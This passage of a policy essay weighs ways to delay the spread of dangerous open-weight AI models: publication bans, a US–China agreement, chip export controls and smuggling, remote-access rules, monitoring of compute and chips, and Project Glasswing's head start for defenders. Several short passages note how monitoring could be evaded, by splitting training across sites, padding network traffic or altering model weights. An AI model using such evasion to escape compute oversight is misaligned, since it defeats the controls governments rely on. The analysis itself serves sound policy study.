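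The Just Security article nevertheless predicts that a hasty ban would fail, because it would not recover downloaded copies and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. The article recommends testing first, with about $60 million a year for CAISI, then standards for cloud companies and software vendors, and then restrictions on the models that do badly. Testing would help customers. Microsoft's documentation, for example, states that the models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes one rule for every country's models, under which access to the American market depends on passing tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That rule addresses misuse more directly, but a developer whose model fails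 the tests loses only American customers and can still release its weights.

In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a letter opposing broad restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the signatories warned Washington against repeating the mistake of over-restricting technology, as some had feared would happen to open-source software in the 1980s. They concede that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern. In the text on Microsoft's website, they call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address it, rather than sweeping limits on techniques that many honest developers also use. The letter does not mention China, although it was published at the height of the quarrel over K3. A separate group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies openly opposed sanctions.

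Other critics focused on what a ban would fail to do. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models, putting American researchers at a disadvantage, and that attackers elsewhere would keep using them too. The Decoder also expects a US ban to do little against cyber threats. Uren adds that Hugging Face's security team used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions in hours instead of days.

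The critics are right about a general American ban on use. It would take the models from defenders under US jurisdiction and leave them with foreign attackers, whom the US government often cannot reach. Their argument is weaker for biological weapons, because having the same model as a bioterrorist would not protect a hospital from the disease. For that danger, it is more useful to ask whether anyone can persuade a foreign developer, or its government, to withhold the weights.

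### China's own reasons to restrict publication

Unlike the United States, China can order Moonshot not to publish its models. In July Uren wrote that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. China already has a suitable law, under which it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its list of controlled technologies in 2020. That gave the government a say in any sale of the app.

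Until now Beijing has had good reasons to let developers publish model weights. Open weights win Chinese companies foreign users, many of whom would hesitate to send those companies their data. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.AI, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". The House committees quote an instruction from China's State Council, its cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

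Those reasons weaken as the models become better known and more dangerous. Chinese developers have begun asking some large foreign users to negotiate licences, so free distribution now competes with sales. Uren doubts that a government that values control so highly will stay comfortable with its companies giving anyone on the internet powerful hacking tools with safeguards that are easy to remove.

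Some developers have already begun to delay releasing weights. Z.AI announced in August that it would hold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had added filters, monitoring and training to refuse malicious tasks, though Baptista and Chen report that critics question how well these would hold up after release. Two weeks may be enough to repair a safeguard, but few hospitals could update all their software in that time.

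A Chinese rule could divide models into tiers, letting developers publish weaker ones freely while keeping the strongest inside the country. The effect on misuse would depend on where Beijing set the threshold. If it restricted only the best Chinese models of the day, each could be published once a stronger one arrived, and the rest of the world would get the same capabilities some months later. That delay might still be useful. Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading abroad permanently would require a threshold fixed at a dangerous level of capability. It would also require controls inside China, because a model that millions of Chinese customers could download would spread to other countries.

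Beijing seems not to have restricted foreign access to its most advanced models. In late November the House chairmen still wrote that it had "reportedly considered" doing so. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model than K3, the same month, so any rules in force by then did not prevent that release.

### An agreement between the United States and China

If both governments restricted their developers, they could achieve a longer delay than either could alone. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rival states share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists. An engineered virus would cross the Pacific, and thieves have as much reason to target Chinese banks as South Korean ones. Such an agreement would not require either military to give up AI.

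In 2004 the United States and China both voted for United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. An AI agreement could start from the same obligation, but unlike nuclear weapons, which governments own, the models belong to private companies, some of which want to give the weights away.

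Experts from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants can test ideas that officials cannot yet propose, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. Official talks were due to begin in September 2026.

The dispute over K3 gave those talks a poor start. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET. The ministry also accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemony". *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described the dispute as a threat to cooperation between the two countries.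 Sanctions on Moonshot might therefore reduce the goodwill the United States needs for the only measure that could stop Moonshot from publishing. Washington might also agree to drop the threat of sanctions in return for a promise to hold back dangerous weights.

Each side would then want to check that the other was keeping its word. Publication is easy to check, since either government could download and test a suspicious model within days, but by then it would be too late to stop copies from spreading. The two sides would do better to exchange test results before release, as the British and American institutes did with K3. They would first have to agree on the tests, and sharing those is risky because a realistic hacking test can reveal which flaws a government knows how to exploit, and a detailed biology test contains dangerous information. They could instead tell each other only whether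 a model passed, but then each would have to trust the other's testers.

The American and Chinese governments would also need to know whether each other's companies refuse dangerous requests from customers. Testers could find out by opening accounts with the other country's providers and asking for forbidden help, if both governments allowed it. Protection against theft is much harder to verify. Each government would want proof that criminals could not steal a restricted model from the other country's companies, but a company would be foolish to show its defences to the foreign government most capable of breaking through them. Neither government could be sure that the other's spies would never pass a model to a friendly militia or a hacker for hire.

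An agreement to delay access to dangerous models could require far fewer enforcement measures than one to deny it permanently. Suppose both governments promised that no developer would publish a model above an agreed danger score until six months after the first such model appeared. Each government could detect a breach by monitoring hosting sites and testing the models posted there, and would lose a few months of delay if the other cheated. An agreement to deny access permanently would also require every stored copy to stay secure indefinitely, and a single undetected security failure could defeat it.

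Imperfect agreements between the United States and China have had some value before. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, although American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. A year or two of partial compliance would not deny access permanently, but it might be enough if the policy aims only to delay it.

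### If a third country keeps publishing

An agreement between the United States and China would restrict access only until a developer in another country published an equivalent model. That developer need not be hostile to either country. Mistral, a French company, has published open-weight models since 2023, and many governments see open weights as their best way to avoid depending on either superpower.

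If a Chinese company plans to publish a dangerous model in July and a developer in a third country will publish an equivalent one in November, withholding the Chinese model delays public access to that capability by four months. The delay may be longer if the other developer has been relying on published Chinese weights or technical reports.

The two governments could try to persuade the third country to cooperate. They might offer its hospitals and security teams supervised access to the strongest models, or share the test results that worried them. Without access, that country would reasonably ask why it should help two richer countries keep the models to themselves. The two governments could also threaten to withhold chips, which would work best on a developer that still needs a large computing cluster to catch up.

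Either approach is manageable with two or three countries. It gets harder as training becomes cheaper, because more countries will have developers who can match a given capability, and each of those countries would have to agree. A six-month delay might require agreement from only the few governments whose developers are close behind the frontier. After several years, a university or small company in a country outside the agreement could match the capability.

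## Monitoring the computers that train and run models

A developer in a country outside any agreement still needs chips, which can't be copied over the internet. AI chips are expensive, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make nearly all the best AI chips, and that these factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Governments with influence over those companies can limit who gets new chips almost anywhere in the world.

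That influence works best against developers of frontier models, who may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips for training. It also works fairly well against companies that serve a model to millions of users, which need large data centres too. It works badly against someone who runs a downloaded model, who needs far fewer chips and may already own them.

### The hardware a downloaded model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 of them.

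In practice it needs more, because the published file is slightly larger and the chips also need room for the text they are processing. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends as a minimum would fit in eight standard servers and draw about 80 kilowatts, which would not look unusual in a factory or a university. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost $192 an hour. A user willing to accept very slow answers could keep most of the weights in ordinary server memory, which export controls on AI chips do not cover.

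A model with 28 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming graphics card of a kind millions of people own.

### Export licences and smuggling

Export licences have the firmest legal basis of all the tools for controlling chips. The US has required them for sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse them. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of normally refusing them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government first allowed those sales in December 2025.

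Far more chips seem to have arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each one probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Their median assumption was 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

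Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). Listings for individual cards offered about 400 cards each on average, enough to run six copies of K3 at Moonshot's recommended size, though the researchers warned that the sellers' stock figures were probably unreliable.

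One disputed case shows how hard it is to track chips after a sale. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if both companies are right, Nvidia at first could not find about $1.7 billion worth of chips belonging to one of its largest customers in the region.

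Some warning signs would have been easy to check. A company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Asking the buyer where it planned to run the servers would have raised doubts.

BIS also created a gap itself when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. Some exporters apparently believed they could then sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries without a licence. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a claim that such subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a licence was still necessary, because the requirement predated the rule.

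BIS has few staff and little money for this work. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees to handle every export it controls, from machine tools to missile parts, and only one officer posted abroad to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. Its yearly budget was about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Bangkok case. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used similar shell companies and false paperwork. Prosecutors can use what they learn about a smuggling route in one case to pursue the next, but usually only after the chips are gone.

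### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese developer can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. As recently as May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called such rentals "perfectly legal", even in data centres inside the United States. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China.

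In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia servers it accessed through Thailand, according to the technology blog Gear Live. Nobody has tested that claim in court.

On 16 November BIS issued an interim rule to restrict these rentals. It took effect three days later, with public comments to follow. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

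The trigger is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the trigger, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

That trigger suits a policy aimed at training. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could train a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in just under four months. They could also run nearly 12 copies of K3 at Moonshot's recommended size. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several operators. If the company connected the chips to train one model, they might count as linked data centres, but an operator that saw only its own part might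 not know they were connected.

The rule also requires case-by-case licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, through which BIS thinks chips are unusually likely to be smuggled. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Overseas data centres that serve customers from the embargoed countries have to identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The text quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) extends those checks to indirect ownership. A shell company like the one MiniMax used to resell American models could pass a check of direct ownership alone.

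The rule legally regulates the chips, not their rental, so BIS has the most influence over operators that plan to buy more American chips. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the trigger have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may challenge them.

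The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over the rentals themselves, but the Senate has not passed it. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

Enforcing the November rule will take continuous work, because a data centre can change its customers every week, whereas a customs officer checks a shipment once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing the use of computing power over time. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen happen before, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote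 access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

Critics argue that such rules only move demand to other suppliers. That is a fair objection to a permanent ban, since Chinese chips will improve and other countries will build data centres. It is weaker against a policy meant to delay developers, because a developer that has to find another 10,000 chips may lose months.

The rule does little about misuse by individuals or criminal groups. A gang headquartered in Spain, which is not under embargo, can rent 64 chips and stay far below the rule's threshold. The same document tightened BIS's hardware controls but formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights, which was BIS's only specific control on them.

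### Registers and reports from cloud companies

With a register of large clusters, a government would know where frontier training can take place. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s working at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The technology for a register already exists. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated shipment tracking and data-centre inspections as ready to use. Very large clusters are also hard to hide, because the servers for 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Officials can use utility records, satellite images and chip sales to help check what an owner declares. Military data centres would be an exception, because few governments would let a rival count the chips inside.

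A register could miss a developer that divides its training among several smaller sites. Researchers keep improving methods for training this way over ordinary internet connections. Barnett suggests capping the total memory of unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, but skilled developers might disguise those transfers. Lowering the cluster size at which owners must register would catch more of these sites, but it would also require more universities and ordinary businesses to register.

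Cloud companies already know who pays for their chips, how many each customer uses and for how long, so requiring them to report anyone who rents 10,000 chips for several weeks would take little new technology. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models, but the Biden administration ended without completing the rule. The November 2026 rule requires some customer checks, but its purpose is to keep Chinese companies from using large amounts of American computing power.

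Reports like these would reveal a large training run unless the customer split its order among many accounts and providers. They would be much worse at finding misuse, because many ordinary companies rent 64 chips for an afternoon and the bill does not show whether a customer used K3 to repair software or break into it.

### Location checks built into chips

A government could also require chips to verify their location. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes less than four milliseconds, the chip must be less than 400 kilometres away. That rules out China, but the chip could be in Malaysia instead of Singapore.

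The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave the technology their lowest readiness rating, meaning that it had no working prototypes or that important details were undecided. A software-based method would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

A location check that works only when the owner cooperates will miss the most determined smugglers, because they can disconnect the chip. Barnett wants future chips to stop working unless they regularly prove their location. This would be harder to evade, but an attacker who broke into the checking system, or an official who misused it, could shut down hospitals and businesses in another country. The requirement also would not affect the millions of chips already sold without the feature, or reveal that a customer in Beijing was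 remotely using a chip that had stayed in Singapore as promised.

### Telling a forbidden workload from a permitted one

To find out what chips are doing, a government would have to inspect their workloads. It could most easily tell whether they are training a large model or running one. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. Chips that are answering users usually work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls during the day.

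An operator can measure power use and network traffic without reading anyone's data. Barnett and colleagues considered data-centre-level monitoring ready, but gave their lowest rating to monitoring through chips or software. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training producing answers. A developer could also add meaningless traffic to disguise a training run.

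Identifying the model that a chip is running is harder. An inspector could compare the weights in memory with a list of banned models, but people can alter a model until it no longer matches, as they can when uploading it to a hosting site. Barnett's alternative is to let chips run only approved models. That would stop altered copies of banned models, but everyone who adapts a model would need approval for their version, including a clinic that fine-tunes one to draft medical notes.

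If an approved model can still do harm, the inspector also needs to know what users ask it, because the chips do the same arithmetic whether the model is looking for a software flaw for a hospital or for the gang attacking it. Even the text may not show whether a user intends harm, since authorised security testers make the same requests as attackers.

Inspecting that text would expose lawful users far more than a chip licence does. The inspector would see patients' records, lawyers' advice to their clients and details of companies' unreleased products. Some cloud customers use chips that encrypt data during processing to hide it from the cloud company. A government that wanted to read this data would have to ban the encryption or require a way round it.

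Monitoring can reveal sensitive information even when it doesn't include the text. A competitor might learn from power and network records that a company has started training a new product, or a foreign spy agency might learn when a defence contractor is busiest. The records would need strong protection, especially if two rival governments used them to check each other.

A better design might have a protected part of the chip check the workload and report only whether it was permitted. Users would disclose much less, though somebody would still have to define "permitted" and deal with wrong answers. Barnett reports that early work exists but needs to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. If governments did not trust the checks, they could demand to see each other's workloads in full. They could also switch chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but that would stop all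 lawful uses of those chips too.

### Which machines to watch for delay and for lasting denial

If the goal is delay, a government mainly needs to watch the clusters that can train a frontier model and the large data centres that could serve a banned model to the public. Most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large sites. Smuggling makes monitoring less effective but not useless, since a developer that relies on smuggled chips pays more and may wait longer.

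Permanently denying access to a model also requires monitoring every cluster that can run it. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for running K3, about 0.01 per cent of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved into China. Controls that stopped 99.99 per cent of that smuggling would still have let through enough chips to run one copy.

The number of inspectors needed depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. For a rough calculation, each equivalent is counted as one chip, and 95 per cent of the chips are assumed to be at large sites. If two inspectors could check 1,000 chips a day at these sites, and each worked 220 days a year, checking them all once would take about 190 inspectors a year of work each. If the other 5 per cent were in groups of 64, and two inspectors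 needed a day for each group, visiting all of the roughly 17,000 places would take another 156 inspectors, who could visit only the places they knew about.

The workload is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The workload would grow more slowly than computing power, because some of the increase would come from larger sites and more powerful chips, but a staff of fixed size would soon fall behind.

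Barnett proposes limiting what small buyers can purchase directly and steering them towards cloud companies. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, and this seems the most practical way to keep track of medium-sized clusters. It would burden hospitals, universities and companies that have good reasons to want their own machines.

Even that would not cover personal computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were within a year of the frontier, and it has not listed a newer measurement. If hacking follows the same pattern, a model running on one of these cards could by spring 2027 have the hacking abilities that Anthropic announced with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Small models have less room for specialised facts, so they might take longer to acquire dangerous knowledge of biology.

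By then, a government that wanted to block access lastingly would have to monitor home computers, including those in countries that had not agreed to the monitoring. Barnett and colleagues gave monitoring consumer hardware their lowest readiness rating. Barnett thinks it is far less burdensome to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model than to monitor every machine that could run it.

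## Using the months gained to strengthen defences

Chip controls, publication bans and agreements between governments may each give defenders some extra months to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit with a dangerous open-weight model.

Strengthening software defences takes five steps. First, somebody has to forecast what the next models will be able to do, so that work can start early. The developer then gives defenders access to a new model before attackers have anything similar. The defenders find flaws and write fixes, and the organisations that use the software install them. Finally, those organisations prepare to recover from attacks that succeed anyway. A hospital, for example, can keep backups and practise working without its computers.

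According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws.

### Project Glasswing

The best real test of a head start for defenders began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to the roughly 50 organisations then in Project Glasswing. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

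Anthropic said in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Fable 5 came out 18 days later with new safeguards, and attackers who couldn't get past them had to wait for GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August. The defenders' head start lasted roughly five months, if its end is taken to be Fasano and colleagues' September report on GLM-5.3.

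After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered serious. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Most partners have not said how many of the flaws they found have been fixed.

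More is known about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic searched this software for flaws itself and reported them to the maintainers, the people who look after each program, often as volunteers. It publishes the running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
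| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports that maintainers received, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |
| Fixes that users installed | Unknown |

Maintainers had received reports on about 13 per cent of the possible flaws and fixed about 12 per cent of those reported. Human checking was probably "the rate limiting step", as Anthropic calls it, for most of the year. Anthropic has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers, some of whom had asked for them, so much of that work has moved to people who were already overloaded. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

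Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. That figure probably leaves out flaws that were still unfixed, which would make it too low.

Companies repaired their own code much faster because they did not have to persuade an outside volunteer to act. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Defenders could therefore have done some of this work without early access to Mythos Preview.

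### The dispute over the results

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of the project. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. That was only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws since then.

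Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why Garrity's total is so much lower than Anthropic's. Garrity's 217 are flaws that the ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic. He also points out that neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. He adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

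Anthropic's broader count also shows faster progress. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put it at 421 in early September, so maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in the following two months, not 15. Even at that rate, they would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them. That estimate may be too long, because some of those flaws will prove harmless and maintainers received roughly half of the reports after early September. Garrity is still right that discovery is far ahead of repair.

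He is also right to question the quality of the reports. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as high or critical in severity, but maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent of the same flaws that highly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic claims that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real, which is consistent with Stenberg's results because that rate covers only the findings that outside firms checked. Maintainers who receive unchecked reports have to weed out the false ones themselves.

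Another of Garrity's arguments is weaker. He found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because the head start worked and left attackers few flaws to exploit.

Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared. In May it gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: maintainers normally had 90 days before Anthropic published a flaw, some fixed flaws without announcing it, and the system for handling reports was already overloaded. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been fixed and that the company was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but doing so means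 outsiders cannot yet judge most of the project's results.

Anthropic has since offered $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The credits could help if Claude can take over more of the checking and repair, but they do not directly pay for more maintainers, whose time is the scarcest resource.

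### When publishing a fix helps attackers

A fix protects only the people who install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that organisations often test an update first in case it crashes their systems, and that many updates require a temporary shutdown. A hospital may have to wait for a quiet night to update the computers in its intensive care unit. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws during delays like this.

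Attackers can also use published fixes to find vulnerabilities. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 built the $1,000 Firefox attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to the browser's 200 million users. The method worked against six recent releases, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026).

The result means that the time between publishing a fix and installing it is more dangerous than before. Before such models were available, attackers needed rare skills to turn a fix into an attack quickly. Now a group with GLM-5.3 and a modest budget may be able to do it before careful users have had a chance to update. Software makers can deliver fixes as soon as they publish them, but they cannot make a hospital install a fix the same day.

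This also affects how many months of delay are useful. According to the financial research company Moody's, flaws under attack typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. If installing other fixes takes as long and the head start lasts five months, a typical organisation will be protected in time only by fixes released in the first two months. With a head start of three months or less, it couldn't install any fixes in time, although people whose browsers update automatically would still benefit.

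Each extra month of delay therefore protects typical users from another month's worth of flaws, as long as maintainers keep producing fixes. Installing fixes faster can achieve the same thing without restricting models for longer. If organisations took one month to install fixes instead of three, a five-month head start would protect them as well as a seven-month one does now.

Anthropic will normally wait 30 days, instead of 90, before publishing details of serious flaws that it reports to maintainers from January 2027, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Once a fix is out, it will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. That second wait protects users less than it used to, because a capable model may be able to work out the details from the fix.

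It is unclear whether defenders can ever finish this work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Platformer that, in the optimistic case, there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Defenders might then be able to fix most of the flaws that matter during one long head start. If each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, they will need a new head start every time.

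### The case for resilience

Some attacks will succeed whatever governments do about access, so many researchers want governments to put more effort into limiting the damage. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread, as flood defences reduce the harm from climate change. They define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt.

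Three kinds of measure can strengthen defences. Some, such as better ways of catching criminals, make an attack harder or riskier to attempt. Others, such as software that detects intruders, stop an attempted attack from succeeding. The rest, such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid, limit the damage afterwards. Many of these measures work even if nobody knows which flaw or which AI model the attacker will use. They also help against attackers who don't use AI.

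Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they think that if it gains only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for the capability becoming widely available. They also fear that governments relying on restriction would need ever stricter controls.

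Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted the same tools and had an advantage because they had better access to the systems they were testing. They therefore expect defenders to adjust to AI models too, if governments pay for the work in places such as schools, hospitals and small public agencies. They do not expect the adjustment to be painless, and recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

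The comparison is useful but understates what has changed. The older tools mostly found places where a program might fail, and an attacker still needed skill to turn one into a working attack. GLM-5.3 also turned flaws into working attacks. Glasswing also suggests that defenders' advantage depends on who they are. Mozilla could repair hundreds of flaws in one release, while volunteer maintainers fell behind.

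Both arguments for resilience also depend on institutions that may not act in time. A president can restrict a company's model much faster than Congress can improve the security of thousands of hospitals. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has invested too little in resilience, partly because it needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies.

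### Defences that take longer than the lag

The same five steps apply to biology, but several take much longer. Toner suggests checking orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines and treatments in advance, though she stresses that she is not an expert in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan favour similar measures and point out that governments can also intervene where an attacker has to obtain materials, equipment or practical skill.

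Some of this could be done within a year. Many large DNA suppliers already check their orders, and extending the checks to the rest matters because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Hospitals can stockpile masks before a pandemic, when they are much easier to buy, and masks work against many airborne diseases, including new ones. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak earlier, but it does not prevent one.

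Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later. This was exceptionally fast, and it built on decades of earlier research. Producing and distributing enough doses took many more months.

A software fix can be ready in the time available. If a maintainer takes two weeks to write it and a hospital takes three months to install it, the hospital is protected after about three and a half months, within Glasswing's five-month head start. This works only if someone reports the flaw early and a maintainer deals with it promptly. A vaccine developed as quickly as the one for COVID-19 would take too long, even if open-weight models trailed in biology by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking. Scientists also cannot start on a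 vaccine for a new virus until they know what the virus is, which may be only after an attacker has released it. A better AI model might help them design the vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test it on people and manufacture it.

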